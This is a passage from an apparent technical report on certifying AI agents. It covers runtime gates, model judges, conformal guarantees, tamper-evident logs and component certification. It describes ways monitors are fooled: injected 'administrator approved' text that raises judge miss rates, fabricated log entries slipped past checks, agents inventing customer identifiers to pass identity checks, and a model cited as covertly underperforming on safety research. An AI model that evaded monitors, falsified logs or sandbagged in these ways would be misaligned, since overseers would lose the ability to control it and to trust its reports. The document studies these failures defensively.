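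A second record reduces privacy because it is another store of information about clients and employees. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data-protection rules that limit how much a firm may collect, but do not work out a solution. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For P-7 these would be the sender, the recipient, the time and the hash of the attachment. An auditor could then match every email to its grant without opening the client's papers.

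## Which rules a runtime constraint can enforce

A gate can stop an unapproved email before it is sent, which an audit of the log cannot do, but only if the firm can state its rule in a form the gate can apply at that point. Some rules cannot be stated that way, however good the software. A certifier who knows which rules these are can reject some vendors' claims without reading any code.

### Violations that show at a definite step

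*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits of any mechanism that watches a running program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule, as reference monitors and firewalls do. Such a mechanism can use the program's past steps and the one it is about to take, but it has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

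Schneider showed that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation becomes definite at some step, after which nothing the program does can put it right. If P is the set of runs that a rule allows, the rule is a safety property when, for every run x,

x ∉ P ⇒ for some n, no run that begins with the first n steps of x is in P

"Never email a press address" is a safety property, because the agent breaks the rule the moment it sends such an email. The term is technical and does not imply that a violation would be dangerous. A ban on emails longer than 500 words is also a safety property.

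A rule can also depend on earlier steps. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on blocks every attempt to send.

Other rules fall outside the class because a monitor can never tell from a finite part of a run that the program broke them. Suppose a firm promises that no client will wait forever for a reply. However long a client has waited, the agent could still reply later, so the monitor can never conclude that the promise was broken.

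Rules about what an email reveals are unenforceable for another reason. Whether an email discloses that a client is ready to settle depends partly on whether the agent would have written something different for a client who wasn't, and a monitor observes only the run that happened. Schneider calls these information flow policies, and notes that mechanisms said to enforce them actually enforce a stricter rule. Tether, for example, does this when it labels harmless text Sensitive.

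A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. A rule that an agent must answer each client within an hour is a safety property, because it has definitely been broken once the hour passes without an answer. But a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the agent, because time keeps passing. Schneider points out that a limit counted in the program's own steps is enforceable, because the monitor can halt the program before it exceeds the limit. The halted agent would then comply with the rule, but the client would still have no reply.

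### Rules that a gate can check exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this analysis to agents, whose actions are often irreversible and carry data such as names and amounts. The paper follows an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
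- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

On Ray's definition, a gate enforces a rule only if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and the gate lets every proposal through unchanged when all of them comply. Without the second condition, a gate that blocks everything would count as enforcing the rule.

The daily cap meets both conditions. The gate keeps a running total per recipient per day and allows a transfer only if the total would stay within the cap. The following example uses a cap of 1,000 and three transfers to one recipient on one day.

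| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 600 | Allow |
| 300 | 600 | 900 | Allow |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | Block |

The blocked transfer does not count towards the total, which stays at 900, so the gate would still allow another 100 that day. The gate can apply this rule without estimating anything. The date has to come from a clock the agent cannot change, or the agent could reset its allowance by moving the date forward.

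The revocation rule is even simpler. The gate stores one yes-or-no value, which changes when the user revokes access. After that, the gate blocks every send.

A certifier may also want to check a set of rules before anyone uses it, for example to see whether the rules can ever block anything, since a drafting mistake could produce a rule that never applies. Ray proves that a program can always decide this for a restricted rule language that covers caps, revocation and requirements to authenticate first. Two simplifications make this possible. Once a total has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so the program has only finitely many cases to consider. And because the cap treats all recipients alike, any possible violation is also possible with a single recipient.

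More expressive languages lose this guarantee. If rules can use two counters that go up and down, and can test whether each is zero, no program can answer the question for every set of rules. A gate could still apply such rules while the agent runs, but the certifier would have no general way to check them beforehand. This is a good reason for a certifier to prefer a less expressive policy language.

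Exact rules are also only as reliable as the facts they use. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026) ran a formal monitor over recorded agent runs and found that more discriminating rules come to depend on content an attacker can write. For example, a firm might allow payments only to accounts named on an invoice that the agent has read. A gate can check this rule exactly, but an attacker can satisfy it by sending an invoice that names their own account. The cap is harder to get around because it uses only the transfer, the clock and a total that the gate keeps.

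### Why a gate cannot guarantee a confirmation

Suppose the firm also wants every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation to the recipient. Ray proves that no gate can enforce this when payments are irreversible.

Suppose the assistant proposes a payment. If it sends the confirmation next, the run complies, so the gate must allow the payment. If it carries on with other work and never sends the confirmation, the run breaks the rule, so the gate should have blocked the payment. The two runs are identical up to the proposal, so the gate must treat them the same way and will make the wrong decision in one of them. Ray shows that neither adding randomness to the gate nor letting it substitute a different action helps.

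Software that can hold a payment back can queue it until the assistant produces the confirmation, then release both. This works only where the payment can wait.

The firm could instead adopt a rule that forbids a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. An agent breaks this rule at a definite step, so a gate can enforce it by tracking whether a confirmation is outstanding. The last payment may still never be confirmed, but there can never be more than one unconfirmed payment at a time. A certifier could truthfully certify that a gate enforces this rule, but should be suspicious of a vendor who says that its gate "ensures every payment is confirmed" when the gate does not hold payments back.

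Schneider found the same limit in online commerce. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing.

### Rules that need a judge

The gate can check only part of the assistant's rule about personal data exactly. If the recipient is on the approved list, no further check is needed. Otherwise, the gate has to determine whether the email contains personal data. A list or counter isn't enough for this, because a phrase such as "the partner who was off sick in March" may identify someone without naming them. The gate therefore has to use a judge, usually a language model or a smaller classifier, which will sometimes be wrong.

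A judge typically gives each proposed action a score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the gate miss fewer violations but wrongly block more harmless actions. For any given miss rate, the available information sets a minimum false-block rate. Ray uses a classical result in statistics to show that no combination of judges using the same information can get below that minimum on a single decision. A vendor that has reached this limit can improve only by giving the judge more information.

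Knowing where an instruction came from can also help a judge identify unauthorised calls. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls in which the action and the instruction were word for word the same. In one call the instruction came from the user, and in the other, unauthorised call it came from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that ignored the source would rate the unauthorised call as more suspicious half the time. A model with 3 billion parameters did so 56 per cent of the time, and one with 7 billion did so 97 per cent of the time. Both models are small by current standards, but the smaller one's result shows that a judge may have the right information and make little use of it.

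Anthropic's evaluation of Auto Mode, its model-based gate for coding agents, illustrates the trade-off in practice. The blog gu-log (2026) reproduces the figures, which compare the gate's first stage with the full system.

| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, out of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
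| Missed, out of 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user intended. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches. In the evaluation, the full system missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

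On 10,000 calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850, and the full system about 40. Anthropic accepted more misses in return, which seems reasonable for a coding tool because developers would probably switch off a gate that made 850 mistaken blocks. A gate that misses one overeager action in six may still be better than a person who approves nearly everything. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that the feature appeared to lead to fewer harmful actions than asking the user for permission. This evidence is only suggestive, since the comparison used sessions that Anthropic's own safety system had flagged and a model graded the harm.

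A judged rule has two error rates, and both depend on the threshold. Ray recommends that vendors report both at the threshold they use. A single figure for how well the judge separates good actions from bad ones does not determine either rate.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

Some statistical methods, such as conformal calibration, go beyond measured error rates and give a guarantee. Conformal calibration does not assume that the judge is accurate.

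The firm collects n examples of actions that did break the rule, and the judge scores each one. The firm then chooses the miss rate δ that it will tolerate. If k of the examples would get past the gate at a given threshold, the method accepts that threshold only if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

With 99 examples and a tolerated rate of 10 per cent, k can be at most 9. This guarantees that the next violation has at most a 10 per cent probability of getting past the gate, provided it comes from the same source as the examples.

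The probability is an average over all the samples the firm might have collected. If the firm's examples happened to be unusually easy to catch, its gate could miss, say, 15 per cent of violations even if the firm applied the method correctly.

The condition about the source is more serious, because an attacker can choose violations unlike the examples. Ray tested this by adding a short passage claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the passage raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. A firm can allow for such attacks by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if it can put an upper limit on how far an attacker could distort the judge's scores. Ray's tests show that the distortion can be large, but they don't establish that limit.

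The firm needs more evidence for longer runs. To keep the chance of any violation at 5 per cent over a run of 20 actions, the simplest approach is to divide the tolerance by 20, giving 0.25 per cent per action. The formula then requires at least 399 examples, all of them caught. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, but the firm then needs complete runs that resemble those it will see in use.

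Finally, the guarantee covers only misses, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it. In Ray's main test, 23 judges scored 132 instructions, 35 of them from attacks. With a tolerated miss rate of 5 per cent, every judge's threshold blocked everything.

The small sample probably explains this. Ray calibrated on half the examples at a time, so each calibration set had 17 or 18 attacks. Even if a judge caught all 18, the formula gives 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, so no judge could have met the target in any other way. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1 per cent of attacks but wrongly blocked 78 per cent of legitimate instructions.

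Heavy blocking also had a cost when Ray placed the 3-billion-parameter judge in front of a working agent. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the gate blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. (Blocking also changes what an agent tries next, so scores on recorded actions would not have predicted these results.)

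A vendor could therefore truthfully claim that its gate is "guaranteed to miss at most 5 per cent of violations" even if the gate blocks every email. A buyer who sees such a claim should ask for the false-block rate and the number and source of the examples.

### Harm that breaks no stated rule

We have assumed so far that the firm has written the right rule. But the main weakness of certifying runtime constraints is that an agent can satisfy every rule and still do damage or fail at its job. For example, an assistant that keeps to its cap of 1,000 can still pay the wrong supplier, or pay 1,000 to each of fifty strangers.

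In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how much confidence these can justify in agents that help commanders plan and direct operations, where the problem could be very harmful.

In one invented scenario, an agent proposes two reassignments. The first moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force commits itself, which leaves the main force exposed. A rule about who may reassign units would treat the two proposals alike. Someone who had foreseen the second could write a rule against it, but testers cannot list every combination of reassignments the agent might propose.

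In another scenario, the agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes. It may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misreading what the commander wants. Both can produce the same new order of priorities, so a gate that inspects that order can't distinguish them.

Richard and colleagues conclude that enforced rules suit the outer limits of behaviour, such as which kinds of action need authorisation. They advise against trying to enforce a mission goal stated in ordinary language, because it is too vague for a computer to prove that it has been met.

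Turning ordinary language into formal rules is difficult even when the rule is clear. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies this step as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Newer models may well do better, and the review gives most of the field's main findings its lowest rating for certainty. But a bad translation is hard to notice, because the runtime constraint enforces the wrong rule without raising an error.

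People make the same kind of mistake when they write rules by hand, such as overlooking one of the ways to send a message. Schneider suggests running the formal rule on particular scenarios and looking for results that its writers didn't intend. A certifier could do this for the document agent with a few dozen past emails.

A gate also can't enforce a requirement to do a job well. As with the rule about confirmations, an agent that has not yet produced an accurate summary could still produce one later, and blocking its actions will not make it do so. When an agent quietly does poor work, a gate has nothing to block. One of OpenAI's models did this on some safety research tasks, according to the company's November 2026 findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

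Blocking bad actions may not lead to good results, even on routine tasks. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop, using two small open models. In the strictest set-up, the same model that proposed each action also checked it against the written policy and sent it back for revision if it failed. Sah and colleagues report that this check intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but they also describe the figure as the share of conversations in which the check stepped in, which is a weaker result. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks correctly and without a violation.

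The agents often got round the identity check by making up a customer's identifier. After a block, they completed the task at most 21 per cent of the time, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. The checking also made the models process 2 to 2.8 times as much text.

The experiment is weaker evidence against runtime constraints than these numbers make it seem. The checker was itself a small language model, and after three rejected attempts the harness let the last one through so that the conversation could continue. No certifier should accept a system that does this. The completion rates were also low partly because the models were weak, and more capable agents would probably recover from a block more often. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a high interception rate as evidence that tasks end safely.

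### What it is worth to limit the damage

Supporters of runtime constraints can accept all of this and still argue that limiting the worst outcome is valuable even if nobody can certify the goal. The airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues supports this argument. On tasks where a gate blocked something, the cheaper model's success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent, so it still failed about two-thirds of the time. But when the cancellation gate worked as designed, it blocked the forbidden cancellations it checked for, even in runs where the agent then failed the task. Reddy and colleagues claim no more than this for their gates.

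A firm can calculate the most it could lose through the payments assistant in a day. A daily cap of 1,000 per recipient does not limit the total on its own, because the assistant could pay any number of recipients. If the firm also restricts transfers to 20 approved recipients, at most 20 × 1,000, or 20,000, can leave in a day. That limit holds even if an attacker controls the model completely, provided that every transfer goes through the gate and the attacker cannot change the list, the caps or the clock. The firm can then decide whether it could bear the loss, or insure against it, without predicting what the model will do.

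Schneider's analysis also shows that such limits are easy to combine. Monitors that each enforce one rule will together enforce all of them, so a certifier can examine the list and the cap separately. Enforcing a stricter rule never violates a looser one, but a firm can keep adding rules until the agent can do nothing useful.

Runtime limits work best when the gate can count the harm, such as money spent, emails sent or files deleted. Reassigning the screening unit can't be counted this way, so the most a gate could do is require a commander's approval. Limits are also less effective when legitimate work requires them to be high. If the firm sometimes has to pay a supplier 500,000, a cap that permits the payment also permits a theft of the same size, so the firm would have to rely on approval for the largest transfers.

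A certificate for the assistant could therefore list its rules and the largest loss they permit. For what nobody can certify, Richard and colleagues suggest giving the evidence an expiry condition and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Here, that person would answer for whether the 20,000 went to the right suppliers.

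## Whether the execution log can be trusted

A certifier who relies on the execution log, for example to confirm that a gate was running throughout March, has to decide how much to trust it.

A log can fail in two ways that need different remedies. If somebody changes or removes entries after the harness has written them, the log loses its integrity. If the harness never records an action, the log is incomplete. The usual protections (append-only storage, hash chains and signatures) address only integrity, so they don't show whether the log is complete or whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

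### What a hash chain detects

Suppose the document agent takes three actions in one run, and its harness logs each with a hash. The hashes shown here are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Action | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the matter folder | none | 7c |
| 2 | Emailed the summary to a journalist | 7c | e4 |
| 3 | Emailed the summary to the client's lawyer | e4 | 19 |

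The harness computes each entry's hash from everything in the entry, including the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes "a journalist" to "the client's lawyer" in entry 2, its hash changes from e4 to, say, 5d. Entry 3 still contains e4, so the chain is broken. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c.

Someone who can rewrite the whole file can repair the chain by putting 5d into entry 3 and recomputing that entry's hash. Append-only storage makes this harder by blocking changes to existing entries, though an administrator can often switch it off. A digital signature stops anyone who lacks the secret key, but if the harness signs its own log, whoever controls the harness can sign a false one. The firm can also give an outsider a checkpoint, here the final hash, 19. The outsider would notice that the rewritten chain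 ends in a different value.

Now suppose the harness sends the email to the journalist but never logs it. The log has two entries, and the entry for the lawyer's email correctly contains 7c. The chain verifies, the signature is valid, and the checkpoint matches because the harness computed it from the two-entry log.

### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Zhao proves that this problem cannot be solved using the log alone. The proof covers any rule an auditor might use to turn records into a verdict. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

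Suppose two histories of March would leave the same records, but the firm's claim about approved emails is true in one and false in the other. The rule uses only the records, so it must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it is true, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

An auditor who has only the agent's log cannot tell whether the harness left out an email. If the agent sends an approved email to a lawyer and an unapproved one to a journalist, but the harness logs only the first, the log is identical to that of an agent that emailed only the lawyer. Any month's log that shows only compliant emails could likewise omit a noncompliant one. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the submitted entries don't help, because an email that never entered the log changes none of them. The same problem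 applies to approvals that only the agent's own interface records.

Disproving a claim is much easier than confirming it. For example, the claim might be that the agent sent no unapproved emails. If the gateway's records show an email to the journalist and a complete log of approvals has none for it, any history consistent with these records includes an unapproved email. The claim is then false even if other records are missing.

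These results depend on Zhao's simplifying assumptions that the gateway and the authorisation server record accurately, and that the agent and its operating team may leave actions out but never invent them. A compromised agent might invent actions, so an auditor should be reluctant to contradict a claim when the agent's own log is the only evidence of the violation.

The proof also covers only rules that use records. A certifier can read the harness's code as well and might establish that it writes an entry before every tool call takes effect. Such evidence would rule out the history with the missing email. Zhao allows for this by describing an independent record as only one way to exclude unrecorded violations. An auditor who gives reasonable rather than absolute assurance might well accept evidence from the code. But harnesses contain many paths for errors and retries, and a reviewer can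 easily overlook one that skips the log.

### A harness that writes falsely

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether an execution log can be trusted using aider, an open-source coding agent. They had aider's harness hash-chain its own log, then made it falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph that the model never wrote, which said that the agent had rerun the tests and all had passed.

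The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, even though the harness's log contained a falsehood each time. A second log, which the team kept outside the harness, exposed the falsehood in every run. The chain's failure was predictable, since a chain protects whatever the harness writes, true or not. The second log's result comes from the easiest of the team's tests, because they knew in advance what was false.

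The same study found that SWE-agent, a widely used research tool for coding, can lose log entries without anybody tampering with it. The harness accepts one tool call at a time. If a model requests several at once, the harness rejects the whole reply and returns a message telling the model to send just one. The log omits both the reply and the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's arguments. Such a log contains nothing false and looks complete. Across 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

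They also examined the code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant lines of code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. The sample excludes closed-source products.

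Of the eleven earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues compared in *Auditable Agents*, only two protect their records against tampering. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare coding agents with operating systems in *Ring-0 by Default* and observe that the agents write their own audit records, without the tamper-proof trail that an operating system keeps. Some agents' transcripts are stored in files that the agents' own tools can edit.

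### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false log. They removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 logs, then asked three language models and a panel of people whether each log was genuine. The changes were subtle enough that a strong model shown the original and the altered copy side by side could not reliably tell which was which.

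| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Genuine logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini scored high mostly because it flagged many logs, including two in five of the genuine ones. When the team asked directly about the aider logs with a missing reply, Claude called 7 of 14 unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. Newer models may read more carefully, but no reader can find an omission that leaves the rest of the log consistent.

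The same models named the software fault from the log in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, but they were worse at judging their evidence. Each had to mark which of its quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, and each overstated the share of such quotations by 18 to 55 percentage points. A certifier who uses a model to review logs should therefore not rely on the model's opinion of how well its findings are supported.

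### A second writer

The auditor needs an independent account of the run. For the March email claim, the mail gateway and the authorisation server provided it. Dai and colleagues built a general version for coding agents. It relies on the fact that every harness has to call a model and act on its environment. One recorder logs the traffic between the harness and the model, and another logs the processes that start and the files that change. Software then compares this outside log with the harness's log. An event missing from the harness's log is an omission, and an event that appears only there is an invention or a rewrite.

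The checks found 109 of 115 alterations in logs that the team had not used to write the comparison rules. They also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine logs when using the exemptions the team had named beforehand. Adding more exemptions cut this to one, but the team chose them after seeing the data. The team therefore fixed every rule before doing 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations in these runs, and the check for invented entries flagged none of the 84 genuine logs. This is good evidence that the method works on unfamiliar logs, at least for coding tasks of up to seven minutes.

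The team also tried to defeat the checks by giving a language model the rules and asking it to slip fabrications past them. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log succeeded. After a one-line fix, all 50 attempts in the next round failed. In a harder test, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of model traffic also contained the false result. The process recorder had logged that the test program reported failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

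The overhead looks moderate. The core of the system is about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The outside log takes up at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checks, and 2.78 times as much as the team stored it. The system still can't fully check the last tool result of a run, because that result never goes back to the model and the outside log holds only a code for whether the program succeeded.

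A second writer can record only the actions that pass through it. Rhodes and Kang, who propose certificates for single runs, classify completeness as an assumption about how the operator deploys the system, which cryptography cannot guarantee. They recommend supporting this assumption by giving only one component the credentials needed to change anything. For the document agent, that would mean giving only the gateway the mail password, so an agent that wrote its own email program could not log in. The certifier would still have to look for routes that need no password, such as uploading a file to a public website.

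Independence is also a matter of degree. Zhao treats the gateway as independent because another team at the same firm runs it, but a manager with authority over both teams could alter both sets of records. Dai and colleagues also assume that the operator is honest, and they looked for a record that the operator does not control. The model's provider had kept its own copy of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. A provider's copy would show that the model asked to email the journalist, but not whether the gateway delivered the message. An auditor could use it to check the firm's records if the provider keeps such copies and will release them.

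### Checkpoints held by another party

Checkpoints deal with a different threat, in which someone rewrites an honest log later. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that publishes them. It chains the entries and groups them into batches, typically of 100. The software hashes the entries in a batch in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one value remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor confirm that one entry belongs to a batch without seeing the others. If M is the value for batch t and H is the hash function, the checkpoint is

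R(t) = H(M(t), R(t − 1))

Each checkpoint depends on all the earlier ones, so a missing batch is detectable. The system publishes only the 32-byte checkpoint on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot change it.

The team tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions for each type of attack.

| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With sealed batches | With published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
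| Changing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry, because no later entry contains its hash. It also could not reveal two conflicting histories, since each is internally consistent and only comparison with an outside copy shows which came first.

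Recording an entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, at the fees and cryptocurrency price that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. Publishing a checkpoint for smaller batches of entries costs more but leaves less of the log exposed. If an agent takes one action a second and the batch size is 100, someone who seizes the machine can rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log undetected, and can write whatever they like from then on.

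Most certificates probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one only when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, and the certifier is a natural candidate for that role. Sending the certifier the latest checkpoint each hour would achieve much the same thing as a blockchain. The operator must also keep the log entries, because a checkpoint without them proves only that some log existed.

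None of this makes a log complete, and the paper lists completeness as something its system does not attempt. If an action bypasses the recorder, the checkpoints will not show it.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and issue a signed statement identifying that program. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway this way in future. A certifier could then confirm that the gateway is the published version, instead of trusting the operator's word that nobody had disabled its logging. They have not built this, so there are no measurements of its overhead.

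Even with attestation, an attacker might steal the key that signs the statements, or the agent might act through a channel outside the protected area. Rhodes and Kang add that even the correct program can take a series of unauthorised actions. Attestation would therefore strengthen a well-placed gateway but do little for one that the agent can avoid.

### Records lost inside the harness and under load

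A complete log of tool calls can still miss the cause of a violation, because a harness also summarises long conversations, writes to memory, restores earlier states and hands tasks to other agents. If a summary drops the user's instruction never to contact the press, the log will include a later email to a journalist but not the reason for it.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds a hash-chained record at eight such points. The method was tested on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7 per cent of the faults, compared with 98.3 per cent for the full records, and neither produced false alarms. The full records also identified the step where the fault began in 98.3 per cent of cases. Most records took 12 to 22 microseconds to write, and they averaged 524 bytes. The planted faults were of kinds the records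 were designed to catch, so results would probably be worse in a real deployment. The method also assumes an honest harness, and the paper leaves open what happens if an attacker floods the log or acts through an unlogged channel.

Ordinary traffic can also cause a log to lose entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate and an auditor that stand between an agent and the operating system and rely on a shared log. The log was complete when the system handled actions one at a time, but it lost entries without any error message when several processes wrote to it at once.

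| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Some entries were also damaged, and the software that read the log silently skipped malformed lines unless a separate check counted them. Jing fixed the loss by making each process lock the file before writing and wait until the entry was on disk. With this fix, no entries disappeared in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

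The exact percentages come from one prototype on one computer, but the mistake, letting several programs write to a file without coordination, is common enough that a certifier should test for it. A firm running eight copies of the document agent could lose nearly a third of its log entries and still pass an audit that tested one copy at a time. The test takes little effort. The certifier runs the agents at peak load, counts the actions at the gateway, and compares the total with the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid the problem by sending every entry through a single writer.

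### When no log survives

Sometimes the auditor has only the agents' output. A report may have passed through several agents and then into an email, with nothing to show which agent wrote which part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose hiding that information in the text itself.

Each agent has a secret key, which slightly shifts the probabilities with which its model picks each token (a word or part of a word). Readers don't notice the shift, but the choices form a statistical pattern. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the text, scores the text inside it against each agent's pattern, and marks the places where the best match changes. The auditor then assigns each stretch of text to the agent whose pattern fits it best. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics with a small open model, adding the patterns made no significant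 difference to accuracy.

With four to six agents, the method assigned between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent from the final text alone. Two language models without the keys did so for at most a third. Earlier watermarking schemes, adapted to the same task, reached roughly 74 to 84 per cent, which means that much of the benefit comes from having a hidden signal of any kind.

A log that identifies who wrote each passage may still not show who caused a failure. In a separate test, a language model read transcripts of failed runs and tried to name the agent responsible. It succeeded in at most 4 per cent of cases when the agents' names were removed, in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent when the names were recovered from the hidden signals, depending on how it searched the transcript, and in 33 to 54 per cent when the original names were left in place. An investigator could use such a result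 as a lead, but it would be a poor basis for blaming a particular component or its supplier.

The method works only if every agent embeds the signal as it writes, and a firm that rents its model would need the provider's help to alter the choice of tokens. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and the study did not test deliberate forgery. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues use these results to argue that investigators can still partly establish who was responsible after logs disappear, but they accept that this cannot check a policy or repair a damaged record. In the document agent's case, the method might show which agent wrote the summary that reached the journalist, but not whether anyone had approved the email.

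## Which components can be assessed apart from the environment

The document agent's model, gateway and log software may come from three suppliers, each of whom would like a certificate that every customer can rely on. A supplier can test its part before knowing where customers will install it, but only by making assumptions about the rest of the system. Whoever assembles the system must then check whether those assumptions hold.

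### How car makers and security evaluators certify parts

Car makers buy parts from suppliers who often don't know which vehicle a part will end up in. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Typical examples are microcontrollers and general-purpose software. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, describes how the supplier and the buyer divide the work.

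The supplier guesses which safety requirements a future vehicle will place on the part, builds the part to meet them, and gathers evidence that it does. It lists these requirements in a safety manual, along with "assumptions of use", which are conditions the buyer must fulfil. The buyer works out what its vehicle requires of the part, compares this with the supplier's list, and checks that every assumption of use holds. If one doesn't, the buyer must add another safeguard or choose a different part. The supplier's evidence applies only if the vehicle matches the environment the supplier assumed.

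Chip makers write this division into their documentation. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use. Renesas gives an example of such an assumption, in which a software part may rely on the surrounding system to protect messages in transit. An assumption that doesn't fit the new vehicle triggers an impact analysis.

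General-purpose parts also often have functions that a buyer doesn't want. ISO 26262 allows them if the buyer can make sure they stay inactive, for example by checking that its own software calls only the functions it needs. The same check would suit a document agent that comes with a code-execution tool the buyer doesn't use.

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, takes a similar approach. The vendor lists assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that only trained staff use it or that nobody connects it to an untrusted network. Evaluators take these assumptions as true, and under the standard they are "not tested in any way". Assumptions may concern only the environment, never the product's own behaviour, and the evaluation should help to expose any that are unrealistic for that type of product. The final conclusion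 is that the product solves the stated security problem if it meets its requirements and its environment does what the vendor has specified.

A vendor that can't get evidence about a third-party component may treat it as part of the environment and specify that it works as intended. If an agent vendor did this with the language model, the certificate would assume that the part most likely to misbehave works correctly. The vendor of a gate can leave the model outside the evaluation with much less harm. Tether's proofs, for instance, hold whichever model the agent uses.

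### What a certifier can establish about each part

The table applies this method to the parts of an agent system. The policy engine is the part of a gate that evaluates the rules. A tool server is a program, often another company's, that provides tools to agents.

| Part | What testers can establish alone | Assumptions | What needs the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Error rates on fixed tests, resistance to known attacks | Prompts, tools and documents resemble those in the tests | Behaviour with this firm's prompts, tools and documents |
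| Prompt | Its wording and version, and whether it contradicts the policy | The model will read it as a person would | Whether the model obeys it |
| Policy engine | That it applies each rule correctly, sometimes by proof | It receives true facts about every action | Whether the rules suit the firm and every action reaches the engine |
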